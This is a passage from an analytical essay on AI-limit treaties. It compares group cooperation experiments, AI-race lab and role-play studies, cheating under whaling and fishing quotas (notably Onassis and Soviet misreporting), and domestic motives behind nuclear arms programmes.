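Boards and cabinets are groups, and groups tend to cooperate less with each other than individuals do. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, found this in a review of 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in situations that gave players reasons both to cooperate and to compete. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups.

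In the repeated game described earlier, greed is the wish to get 15 by cheating instead of 10 by complying. Fear is the worry about getting only 2 because the other player has cheated. Greed roughly corresponds to the profit motive and fear to the security motive. But a state may cheat to gain a military lead over a rival it does not fear, and a company may cheat because it fears bankruptcy.

Some experiments separate fear from greed by varying the size of each side, since facing a group should increase fear and belonging to one should increase greed. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments with this design. Players cooperated most when one person faced another and least when three people faced three others. When one person faced a group of three, both the individual and the group cooperated at rates between those two. Both fear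 and greed therefore seem to matter.

Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap between groups and individuals when the experimenter had the opponent cooperate than when the opponent reciprocated. A player has little to fear from an opponent who always cooperates, so greed is the more likely reason for exploiting one. An opponent who reciprocates punishes exploitation, which is a reason to back limits on AI with quick, predictable penalties for both companies and states.

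The gap in cooperation between individuals and groups was larger when participants could communicate freely, probably because talking helps individuals more. Distrust makes a group's promises harder to believe, and a group that does believe a promise is more likely than an individual to take advantage of it. Mistakes could do similar damage under an AI limit, because a government that already expects others to cheat is more likely to retaliate when a harmless data centre looks like a violation.

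Most participants in studies of the gap have come from individualistic cultures such as the United States and the Netherlands, but *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports that researchers have also found it in Japan, outside laboratories and in a negotiation task. The choice of game is a bigger limitation. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* that most of the research has used the prisoner's dilemma. Greed would matter much less in a stag hunt, which is how Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence.

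Companies and states are both groups, so these findings do not show that states are harder to restrain than companies. Small groups of students in a laboratory also lack the lawyers, shareholders, generals and voters who can restrain a board or a cabinet or push it to defect.

### Patience and skill among policymakers

The discount factor in a model stands for a whole company or state, but individuals negotiate treaties. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, tested whether negotiators' personal traits matter. They surveyed 509 university students and 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, senior officials and business strategists. Each person decided how many countries to invite to negotiations on an imaginary trade agreement and whether to ratify the result. The researchers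 told a randomly chosen group that an independent body would promptly punish violators by taking away some of the treaty's benefits, and told the rest that the treaty had no formal means of punishment.

Hafner-Burton, in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law* (2021), explains how the team measured patience and strategic skill. To measure patience, they had people make twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty days. To measure strategic skill, they had each person pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a set multiple of the average won. If the multiple is two-thirds, someone who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, and someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22.

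Patient and strategic people preferred to invite more countries, which would bring larger benefits but make bargaining harder. Enforcement made people more willing to ratify, but the difference associated with strategic skill was twice as large. The smaller elite sample showed similar patterns. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for enforcement, because the researchers assigned the clause at random. They could not assign patience or skill, so patient and strategic people may favour treaties for some other reason.

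On average, the elites were more patient and more strategic than the students, though they varied widely. Experiments on students may therefore make agreements between governments look too fragile. But willingness to wait a month for extra money is weak evidence of how a minister would act during a military crisis or just before an election.

Doubts about their own country's reliability also discourage policymakers from cooperating. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) surveyed 95 American policy elites with an average of 22 years' experience. Respondents were less willing to join a trade agreement if their own country had a 50% chance of breaking it later, even when there were no formal penalties for doing so. The most patient respondents seemed the most reluctant, though the researchers treat that finding as tentative.

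Officials who doubt that they can control their own AI companies might reject a limit for the same reason. The expectation that companies will cheat for profit could therefore weaken a treaty before any company breaks it.

The surveys provide less evidence about security-driven defection. The imaginary treaty concerned trade, and each country gained more from joining if others joined too. Respondents did not have to consider whether a partner would use its gains to build a stronger army. The researchers also compared elites with students, so the results do not show how executives differ from officials.

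### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

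The researchers set the maximum risk, which a participant reached by choosing unsafe development every time, at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Raising an already large penalty may therefore do little to slow a race, at least when the penalty is uncertain and comes only at the end.

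The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without first-round choices. When a participant had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead did not reduce the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. The researchers also did not plan these comparisons before the experiment,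 so another team needs to repeat them.

Both participants in a pair had the same payoffs, so the experiment cannot show whether profit or security is the stronger motive. Participants who responded to an opponent's unsafe choice may have feared losing or wanted more money. The harm from carelessness fell only on the participant who took the risk, unlike the harm from an AI disaster. Laboratory payments also cannot reproduce a government's fear of losing a war.

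### Role-played races between companies and states

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which two teams act as the United States and China and two act as technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, teams divide their research effort and take up to two policy actions, some in secret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three facilitators describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

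The players usually knew more about AI than the general public. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen more than half were training to do so. AI companies arranged four of the games. Players were mostly young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America, so the teams playing China mainly show how such people imagine China.

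In most games, states raced through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, states raced each other directly, usually after taking control of companies that were better at research than they were. Races purely between companies tended to develop when governments left them alone and ignored the risks. The most common pattern therefore mixed profit and security motives, with companies providing the technology and governments providing money and protection.

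Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and teams often broke those agreements. The facilitator asked each team privately whether it wanted to comply or cheat. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. For example, a team playing Microsoft might sign a treaty against advancing AI before the necessary safety research was complete, then keep advancing it in secret.

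Company teams were generally less responsible about safety than either government, even though they spent much of their time telling governments how important it was. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. States were more dangerous when they were losing, and in quite a few games the side that was behind, usually a government with its allied company, attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI first. A few games ended with nuclear weapons being used.

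No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI risks. But the players had a few hours to win, and their decisions put no real jobs, elections or lives at risk. A real board might be more cautious, or it might face commercial pressure that no game can reproduce.

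The facilitators also influenced the results they describe. They helped design the game, judged whether actions succeeded and wrote the paper. They built in the assumption that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Their account relies partly on memory, since they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Statements such as "in most games" are therefore impressions rather than measured frequencies, and cannot be used to estimate how often real companies or states would cheat.

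Good outcomes usually followed cooperation between states, including joint safety research and common regulation. Pausing before building the most advanced systems also helped, because it gave teams time to check that their AI was safe. The facilitators came to think that rivals also needed a promise that each could keep its own form of government, since a state that feared domination had a reason to attack. Teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification for both companies and states. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

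## Whaling and fisheries under international catch limits

The players in those games risked little more than their time. Whalers and fishing fleets have worked under real international limits since the 1930s, and researchers have uncovered many of the catches they hid. Whaling is especially useful for comparing motives, because private companies and a state-owned fleet hunted the same animals under the same treaty. Whalers killed about 3 million whales in the twentieth century, according to NOAA Fisheries (2015), the US fisheries agency.

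### One quota for every fleet

Whaling companies limited their own catch before governments managed to do so. After a glut drove down the price of whale oil, the companies formed a cartel in 1932 and agreed on a quota. This reduced the catch for two years, though the price did not recover. Governments signed treaties in 1931 and 1937, but established whaling nations ignored the first. The second shortened the season, so ships worked faster. In December 1946 fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which aimed to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. Its members meet as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits.

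The IWC set a single annual limit for the Antarctic, at first 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each of these yielded about the same amount of oil. The unit suited an industry that wanted to control oil production, but it did little to protect the rarest species, since a crew could fill a whole unit by killing one blue whale, however few were left. Separate rules protected calves, nursing mothers, undersized animals and right whales, and limited the hunting of humpbacks.

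The convention did not let the IWC divide the limit among countries, since established whaling nations might have used national quotas to keep newcomers out. Fleets reported their catches each week to a bureau in Norway, which announced the end of the season for everyone as the total approached the limit. Any whale a fleet left alive could go to a competitor, so companies, without having to break any rules, bought more and faster boats to catch as much as they could before the closing date. IWC members called the result the "Whaling Olympics".

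In 1958 the five main whaling countries began to negotiate national shares outside the IWC, and they took four years to agree. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) reports that the Netherlands at one point held up the talks over ten units out of a total of 15,000. It eventually received 900 units and caught only 457 in the following season. Two historians of whaling, Tønnessen and Johnsen, concluded that the Dutch company mainly wanted to prevent an agreement, because without one it could hunt freely. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention during the dispute. In the 1959–60 season countries set their own limits, and the fleets together took 15,512 units, about 1,000 more than the IWC's earlier limit.

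### Opting out and waiting

Any member could exempt itself from an IWC decision by objecting within 90 days. One objection gave the other members a reason to object too, since they would otherwise have to limit their catch while a competitor did not. When the IWC tried to lower the limit to 14,500 units in the mid-1950s, seven countries objected. Members could also issue permits to kill whales for research, outside any quota. The Soviet Union often did this in the Antarctic, but no scientific publications resulted.

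From 1955, IWC members regularly set higher catch limits than the commission's scientists recommended. Dutch scientists disputed the evidence that whales were declining, and other delegations used the uncertainty as a reason to wait. The limit did not fall to 4,500 units until 1965–66, after three independent experts had assessed the Antarctic stocks.

Each country was responsible for enforcing the catch limits on ships that flew its flag. Each factory ship, a large vessel that processed the whales smaller boats caught, was supposed to carry inspectors from its own government. Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, but none sailed until 1972.

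### A private fleet under a borrowed flag

Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, entered Antarctic whaling in 1950, when the price of whale oil was four times its 1937 level. His factory ship, the *Olympic Challenger*, sailed under the flag of Panama, a "flag of convenience" because Panama registered foreign-owned ships and required little of their owners. A Hamburg company managed the fleet for the first few years, and nearly all of its 600 crew were German.

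Panama announced in 1948 that it accepted the whaling convention but did not ratify it until December 1953. Barthelmess (1996) points out in *»Olympic Challengers« Verstösse gegen Walfangbestimmungen, 1950-1956* that the catches of Onassis's fleet in its first three seasons were therefore not formally illegal. They were still defection by the definition used here, because Onassis gained from staying outside rules that his competitors had accepted.

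The fleet hunted before the season opened and after it closed. It had no inspectors during its first Antarctic season. Panama sent some in April 1951, after other whaling nations complained to the United States. A German biologist on board reported that the inspectors enjoyed themselves, did not know their duties and monitored nothing. More than half of the sperm whales the crew killed on that voyage along the Chilean coast were under the legal size.

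The company also falsified its reports. In the 1955–56 Antarctic season it killed 2,726 humpbacks but reported only 199. It also reported 2,115 fin whales when it had killed 939, so that the oil from the illegal humpbacks appeared to come from a legal catch. Its true catch of blue, fin and humpback whales was about 1,660 blue whale units, a third more than the roughly 1,240 it reported, so the fraud hid additional whaling as well as the killing of protected animals.

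Onassis's competitors did much of the policing. The Norwegian Whaling Association, whose members were losing whales to his fleet, paid its crew members about 108,000 marks for microfilmed records, photographs and sworn statements. In 1956 Norwegian companies used this evidence to get courts to seize a cargo of oil in Hamburg and the *Olympic Challenger* in Rotterdam. In response, Onassis had a Norwegian factory ship seized. By the time the two sides settled, he had sold the fleet to a Japanese company.

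An earlier punishment failed because Onassis had insured himself against it. In November 1954 the Peruvian navy seized his factory ship and four of its catcher boats for whaling within 200 miles of the coast, a zone that most seafaring countries did not recognise. Insurers at Lloyd's of London paid the $3 million that Peru demanded. They also paid Onassis $30,000 for each day of detention, more than the fleet's running costs of roughly $25,000 a day.

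### A state fleet with a plan to fulfil

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1946, and its fleets began breaking the rules in 1948. Using secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimated that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales between the 1930s and the 1980s and left about 179,000 of them unreported. The false Soviet figures for the Antarctic followed the same pattern as Onassis's.

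| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons between 1959 and 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left to catch.

Production targets drove the fraud. State planners set each fleet's target without considering how many whales were left, and crews that met or exceeded it earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary. The next year's target then often rose to match what the fleet had just achieved. *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), a memoir by a biologist who had sailed with the fleets, describes the same logic elsewhere in Soviet industry, where factories turned new equipment into scrap to meet the plan's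 target for scrap.

Soviet inspectors recorded how production targets led the *Dalniy Vostok* whaling fleet to break catch rules. In 1966, 73% of the fleet's catch violated the rules, and it still missed its target. When its inspectors tried to enforce the size limit for sperm whales in 1968, a deputy fisheries minister told them to help the captains take all measures needed to fulfil the plan. Later the fleet received two telegrams at the same time, one condemning the illegal catches and the other suggesting that it produce another 12,000 tons. After the inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, the catch fell sharply, and at one point the fleet caught nothing for three days. The fleet then continued to kill undersized whales and nursing mothers because it could not meet the target without them.

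This fraud was not clearly driven by either profit or security. It brought no military advantage, and the fleets produced commercial goods such as oil and meat, but they did not have to make a profit to survive. Some internal reports suggest that the large fleets were profitable until the end of the 1960s, but the state set the prices, so the figures are a poor guide to what whaling really cost. The crews wanted their bonuses, and the ministry wanted to meet its plan. The worst known offender in a commercial industry was a state enterprise, so government control does not protect against the pressures usually blamed on profit.

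The Soviet Union was also harder to confront because it was a state. In the 1950s its delegates supported lower catch limits. Norwegian whalers suspected in 1960 that it was ignoring the limits itself and wanted them to bind only its competitors. They did not accuse it at the IWC because they feared that it would withdraw and make any agreement impossible. The IWC also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Norwegian companies had used bribes and lawsuits against Onassis, but they had no comparable way to obtain Soviet records or sue a Soviet ministry in Hamburg.

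There were plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catches. The three experts who assessed the Antarctic stocks found that other countries' catches per day of effort were falling steadily while the Soviet figures varied erratically, so they left out most of the Soviet data. One of them, Sidney Holt, recalled a Soviet fleet captain advising him not to waste much time on it. Soviet whalers also returned two marking tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. People suspected cheating, but nobody guessed its scale until Russian scientists revealed it after the Cold War.

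The Soviet Union may look worse than other countries partly because its archives became available. Japanese companies falsified the size and sex of whales at shore stations, and one estimate puts the unreported catch of Japan's factory fleets at several hundred whales per fleet. Ivashchenko and Clapham found no evidence that these fleets cheated on the Soviet scale, but the Japanese industry has been much less open to investigation.

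The unreported Soviet catch was also only about 6% of the 3 million whales killed during the century. Better enforcement would have saved many humpbacks and right whales, but it could not have made up for limits that were too high, or for the decades of hunting before limits existed.

### What observers changed

The Soviet Union delayed the introduction of international observers for years. It refused to discuss them while some whaling countries remained outside the convention, then demanded a new division of the quota first. At one point its commissioner said that only observers from communist countries could join Soviet fleets. A secret Soviet report had already considered what the fleets would lose under honest observation, noting that about 60% of the whales they were taking in the Antarctic were caught illegally. In 1971–72, the last season without observers, three fleets with a combined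 quota of less than 1,000 units caught more than 2,100.

Large-scale illegal whaling stopped once observers came aboard in 1972, but smaller violations continued. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher boat would radio ahead when it had a forbidden whale, and the factory ship's crew would distract the observer for the half hour they needed to cut up the animal.

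Another weakness was that Japan and the Soviet Union, which shared an interest in whaling, supplied the observers for each other's fleets. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and allowed them at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Rivals with opposed interests, such as two nuclear powers, would have more reason to report a violation.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from observation. The IWC replaced blue whale units with separate limits for each species at about the same time, and there were fewer whales left to catch.

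### Why an owner might choose extinction

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner of the whales could maximise profit by killing every one, if the whales multiplied more slowly than money grew in the bank. The decline of whales is commonly explained by the lack of an owner, which meant that no company could benefit from leaving them alone. Clark's result suggests that ownership might not have saved them.

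Suppose a company owns 1,000 whales and earns $10,000 from each one it kills. If the whale population grows by 3% a year, the company can kill 30 whales a year without shrinking the population, and earn $300,000 a year. If it kills them all now, it earns $10 million, which brings in $700,000 a year if invested at 7%. Conserving the whales pays better only if the interest rate is below 3%.

An interest rate of 7% corresponds to a discount factor of 0.93, above the 0.56 that players in the repeated game described earlier needed to keep to an agreement if they detected cheating at once. A company can therefore be patient enough to cooperate with a competitor but too impatient to preserve a slow-growing resource. In that case a cartel or merger would end the race between fleets, but the companies would still deplete the whales.

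The example leaves out two reasons for restraint. First, whales become more expensive to find as they become rarer, and an owner will stop hunting if the last ones cost more to catch than they are worth. In one version of Clark's model, extinction is the most profitable choice only when the interest rate is more than twice the highest rate at which the population can grow. Second, killing all the whales at once would drive down their price. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) allows for benefits that do not rise in proportion to the catch, and finds that extinction is then optimal only if the stock is already small and grows slowly compared with the interest rate. But *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a species cannot recover below some minimum number, wiping out a small stock can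 be more profitable than conserving it at any interest rate.

A government could discount future catches at a lower interest rate than a company would, and so conserve more. Soviet planners instead set each year's target as if later catches did not matter.

### Limits that held

North Pacific fur seals were among the first animals saved by a treaty. They bred on islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, where hunters could select young males and spare the females. Canadian and Japanese crews instead shot seals at sea, killing many nursing mothers and losing many of the bodies. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban hunting at sea.

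Canada and Japan gave up the most, so the treaty compensated them. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins from their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan shared 30% of the skins from its smaller herd among the other three countries. All four countries could gain because hunting on land was cheaper than hunting at sea and let the herd grow, which made each country's share more valuable. If the payments stopped, Canadian and Japanese hunters could return to sea. This threat remained strong as the herd recovered, which avoids the problem described earlier of a leader who stops paying once it no longer fears a race.

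The treaty also closed the members' markets to skins taken illegally at sea and let each country's navy seize the others' ships, although a seized ship's own country held the trial. The main American herd grew from a few hundred thousand animals at most to well over a million by mid-century. Japan left the treaty at the start of the 1940s, complaining that the seals were eating too many fish, but the four countries agreed on a new one in 1957.

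Commercial whaling mostly ended for different reasons. Vegetable oils replaced whale oil in margarine and soap, the remaining whales became harder to find, and Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling during the 1960s. Public opinion in many countries turned against whaling. Countries that did not hunt whales joined the IWC, and in 1982 its members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Most of the countries that voted in favour lost little or nothing from the ban.

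The threat of trade sanctions influenced some of the countries that still had a whaling industry. Japan objected to the ban but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to reduce its fishing quota in American waters. The United States had ended Japanese fishing there by 1988 anyway, which removed the threat. Japan had meanwhile begun killing whales under research permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway still hunts whales under its objection to the ban.

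The science writer Jeremy Cherfas concludes from Clark's work that a slow decline under limits and moratoria may have kept the whaling industry alive longer and increased the total number of whales killed. If whaling had collapsed commercially, he reasons, a fair number of whales would probably have survived, and few investors would have paid for a new fleet once the whales recovered. This is speculation, and some populations were already so small that a final season of unrestricted hunting could have destroyed them.

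### Illegal fishing and the money behind it

Fisheries still have many of the problems that whaling had. Companies can evade catch limits by registering a boat under a flag of convenience, changing its name or transferring its catch to another ship at sea. A French captain arrested for illegal tuna fishing compared himself to a driver: "If I know there are no police, I'm going to speed." In 2006 an investigation showed that Japan had been taking or importing southern bluefin tuna illegally for at least 20 years, and Japan had to accept a much smaller quota.

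In the most widely quoted global estimate of illegal and unreported fishing, David Agnew and colleagues used data from the early 2000s to calculate in 2009 that it amounted to between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. The wide range shows how uncertain such figures are. Satellites have since made it easier to find ships but not to tell which ones are breaking the law. In 2024 a team that combined radar images with public tracking signals found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, though many of them fish legally. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that about 35% of the world's marine fish stocks were overfished.

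Controls at ports and markets avoid some of the difficulty of policing the open sea. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, countries refuse entry or services to foreign boats that they believe have fished illegally. The European Union (EU) requires a certificate of legal catch for imported fish and can ban imports from countries that fail to control their fleets. The EU formally warned Thailand in 2015. Thailand rewrote its fisheries law and improved how it tracked its boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019.

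Several controls together helped reduce illegal fishing of the Patagonian toothfish, an expensive fish from the Southern Ocean. Estimates of the illegal catch fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season to a few thousand by the mid-2000s. Over that period, importing countries began to require catch documents, and Australia and France sent patrols. Legal fishing companies also offered rewards for information about poachers, much as Norwegian whalers had paid Onassis's crew. Some of the decline may have occurred because there were fewer fish left to catch.

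These measures work best against companies that need to sell abroad, and less well when a government is paying its fleet to fish. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that governments gave fisheries about $35 billion in subsidies in 2018, of which about $22 billion helped fleets catch more, for example by making fuel or new boats cheaper. China paid the most. Another group calculated that, without subsidies, more than half of high-seas fishing grounds would be unprofitable at current fishing levels. Although private owners receive the money, states are responsible for part of the pressure on fish stocks, as the Soviet state was in whaling.

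After two decades of negotiation, members of the World Trade Organization adopted an agreement on fishing subsidies in 2022. It came into force in September 2025, once two-thirds of the members had accepted it. It forbids subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing on the high seas outside the control of any regional body, and for fishing overfished stocks, except where there are efforts to rebuild them. Members can use the WTO's dispute procedure against a government that breaks these rules, a means of enforcement that the whaling convention never had. But the agreement still allows most subsidies for fuel and new boats. If members don't agree on broader rules by September 2029, it will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

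### How far the comparison reaches

Because no government thought that catching fewer whales would make it lose a war, whaling and fishing provide evidence about commercial pressure and about how states behave as owners, but almost none about security-driven defection from a limit on AI. They do show that the motive for cheating is separate from the power to resist punishment. The Soviet fleet had little to gain beyond oil, meat and meeting its production plan, but state ownership protected it from accusations that a company would have faced. An AI company that became closely tied to its government might gain similar protection, even if it only wanted revenue.

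Whalers also had a reason for restraint that AI companies may lack. Whales left in the sea produce more whales, so a successful limit increases later catches. A company that trains a smaller model than it could have does not get a more valuable one later as a result. It benefits from a limit only if the limit saves it money or prevents a disaster that would harm its business. Under the fur seal treaty, countries shared a growing harvest of skins. Parties to an AI agreement would need something else to share, such as access to technology.

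Whether companies share a quota also matters. Finke's cap applies to each model's training, so one company's training run would not use up another's allowance. A worldwide budget for computing power, open to whoever used it first, could set off the same kind of race as the single Antarctic quota did.

Whale oil and fish have to pass through a port before anyone can sell them, but a trained model can cross a border as a file, or stay unsold inside the company that made it. A company could also build its data centre in a country outside the agreement, much as Onassis used the Panamanian flag. Members could still refuse to sell the company chips or buy its services.

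Whaling also ended after cheaper substitutes had eliminated much of the demand. Governments that want to restrain AI would have to do so while demand for it is growing.

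## Nuclear arms competition and the domestic interests behind it

Scientists, armed services, contractors and politicians have all gained from building nuclear weapons. If these domestic interests caused much of the nuclear arms race, the race gives less support than it appears to for the idea that fear between states defeats international limits. It looks like the clearest case of security-driven competition because governments own the weapons and no company can sell them to the public.

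### Three explanations for the bomb

In the 1990s most American policymakers and scholars thought that states sought nuclear weapons when they faced a serious military threat and had no other way to meet it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) called this the security model and compared it with two others. In the domestic politics model, a coalition of scientists, officers and politicians pushes for the bomb because its members benefit from the programme. In the norms model, leaders seek the bomb, or give it up, because of what that choice symbolises about their country.

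The Soviet bomb program fits the security model. In August 1945 Stalin reportedly told the officials in charge of it that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would "remove a great danger from us". In this model, each state that builds a bomb gives its own rivals a reason to build one too.

India is Sagan's best example of domestic politics shaping a country's decisions about nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war. Indian officials argued for years about whether to build their own, rather than starting a crash programme or seeking firm protection from a nuclear power, as a frightened government might have done. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors, while the prime minister opposed a bomb partly because of its cost. A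 later head of the commission stopped preparations for a bomb.

After Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, died in 1971, scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and India tested a device in May 1974. The defence minister had ten days' notice and the foreign minister had two. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. The evidence that domestic politics motivated the test is circumstantial, as Sagan admits, because Gandhi never explained her decision. When India tested weapons again in 1998, it cited the threat from China.

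Sagan illustrates the norms model with France, where Charles de Gaulle seems to have valued the bomb mainly as proof that the country was still an independent great power. The usual security explanation is that France lost faith in American protection after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced it to withdraw its troops from Egypt. But the French government had begun secret weapons research in December 1954. Britain already had the bomb and had to withdraw too. Italy, Norway and several other European countries faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build the bomb.

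Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly. He also pointed out that the security model looks stronger than it is, because leaders prefer to say they acted in the national interest, and a historian who starts from a decision to build the bomb can nearly always find an earlier threat that might have caused it.

### Commercial reasons to give up the bomb

Business interests can also favour restraint. Solingen (1994) argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that a government's nuclear policy depends partly on how its supporters make their money. Banks, exporters and companies that need foreign capital lose when a suspected weapons programme leads other countries to withhold loans, technology or trade. Governments that rely on these groups therefore tend to accept nuclear limits. State enterprises, protected industries and nationalist movements have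 less to lose from isolation, and some profit from large military programmes.

Argentina and Brazil ran expensive nuclear programmes in the 1970s that could have led to weapons. They moved towards joint restraint in the 1980s and announced in 1990 that they would abandon any plans for weapons. Sagan, drawing on Solingen, notes that the threat to Argentina had not fallen, since Britain, a nuclear power, had defeated it in the Falklands in 1982. The main change was that new governments wanted access to world markets and had little use for costly state industries. But the two countries' military rulers had already started to cooperate in 1980, so economic reform cannot fully explain the restraint.

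Brazil may have found it easy to give up pursuing a bomb because it felt secure. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), which argues that proliferation has strategic causes, quotes a Brazilian navy minister as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

Solingen limits the theory to states that were undecided about nuclear weapons, and accepts that security competition almost entirely explains why the first five nuclear powers acquired them. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting whether a middle-sized country would join an AI agreement than whether the United States or China would. Later, in *Author's Response*, Solingen stressed that leaders who want economic growth through trade have reasons to avoid the drawbacks of a bomb, including damage to their country's reputation. The theory also assumes that the forbidden product is a burden on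 business, but a limit on frontier AI would restrict something many exporters want to sell or use.

Commercial interests supported the research that led to South Africa's nuclear weapons. The research began in 1971 with the approval of the minister of mines, and the nuclear power and mining industries backed it because they hoped to use nuclear explosions in mining. The first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. The government later explained its six nuclear weapons as a response to Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola, but those troops arrived in 1975, four years after the research began.

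### The missile gap

The United States and the Soviet Union were real rivals, but American officials often had to guess how strong the Soviet Union was. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence officials officially predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

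The analysts had almost no direct evidence. Fred Kaplan's history of the episode, which Bird and Bird reprint in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the estimate to an earlier mistake about bombers. American observers had counted 28 Soviet bombers at an air show in 1955, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. When the predicted bomber fleet did not appear, analysts concluded that the Soviet Union must be concentrating on missiles.

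By 1960 the armed services disagreed widely, although they had the same data.

| Forecast made in 1960 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | about 200 |
| CIA | about 140 |
| Army and Navy | about 50 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number during the controversy at four. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union in these years. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, intelligence officials cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, but this was still too high.

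Each service's forecast of Soviet forces favored its own budget. The Air Force wanted several thousand ICBMs, which a large Soviet force would justify. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and benefited from a low estimate, so the CIA and Air Force dismissed their figures as self-serving. Those figures were the closest to the truth. The Navy's also had a poor reputation because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

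The Air Force also accepted studies that found its bombers vulnerable to surprise attack when the proposed remedy was more bases and more flying, which would wear out the bombers and bring replacements sooner. But it resisted putting the bombers in underground shelters. Officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion or more, but Kaplan thinks they mainly feared that safer bombers would weaken the case for the rest of the programme.

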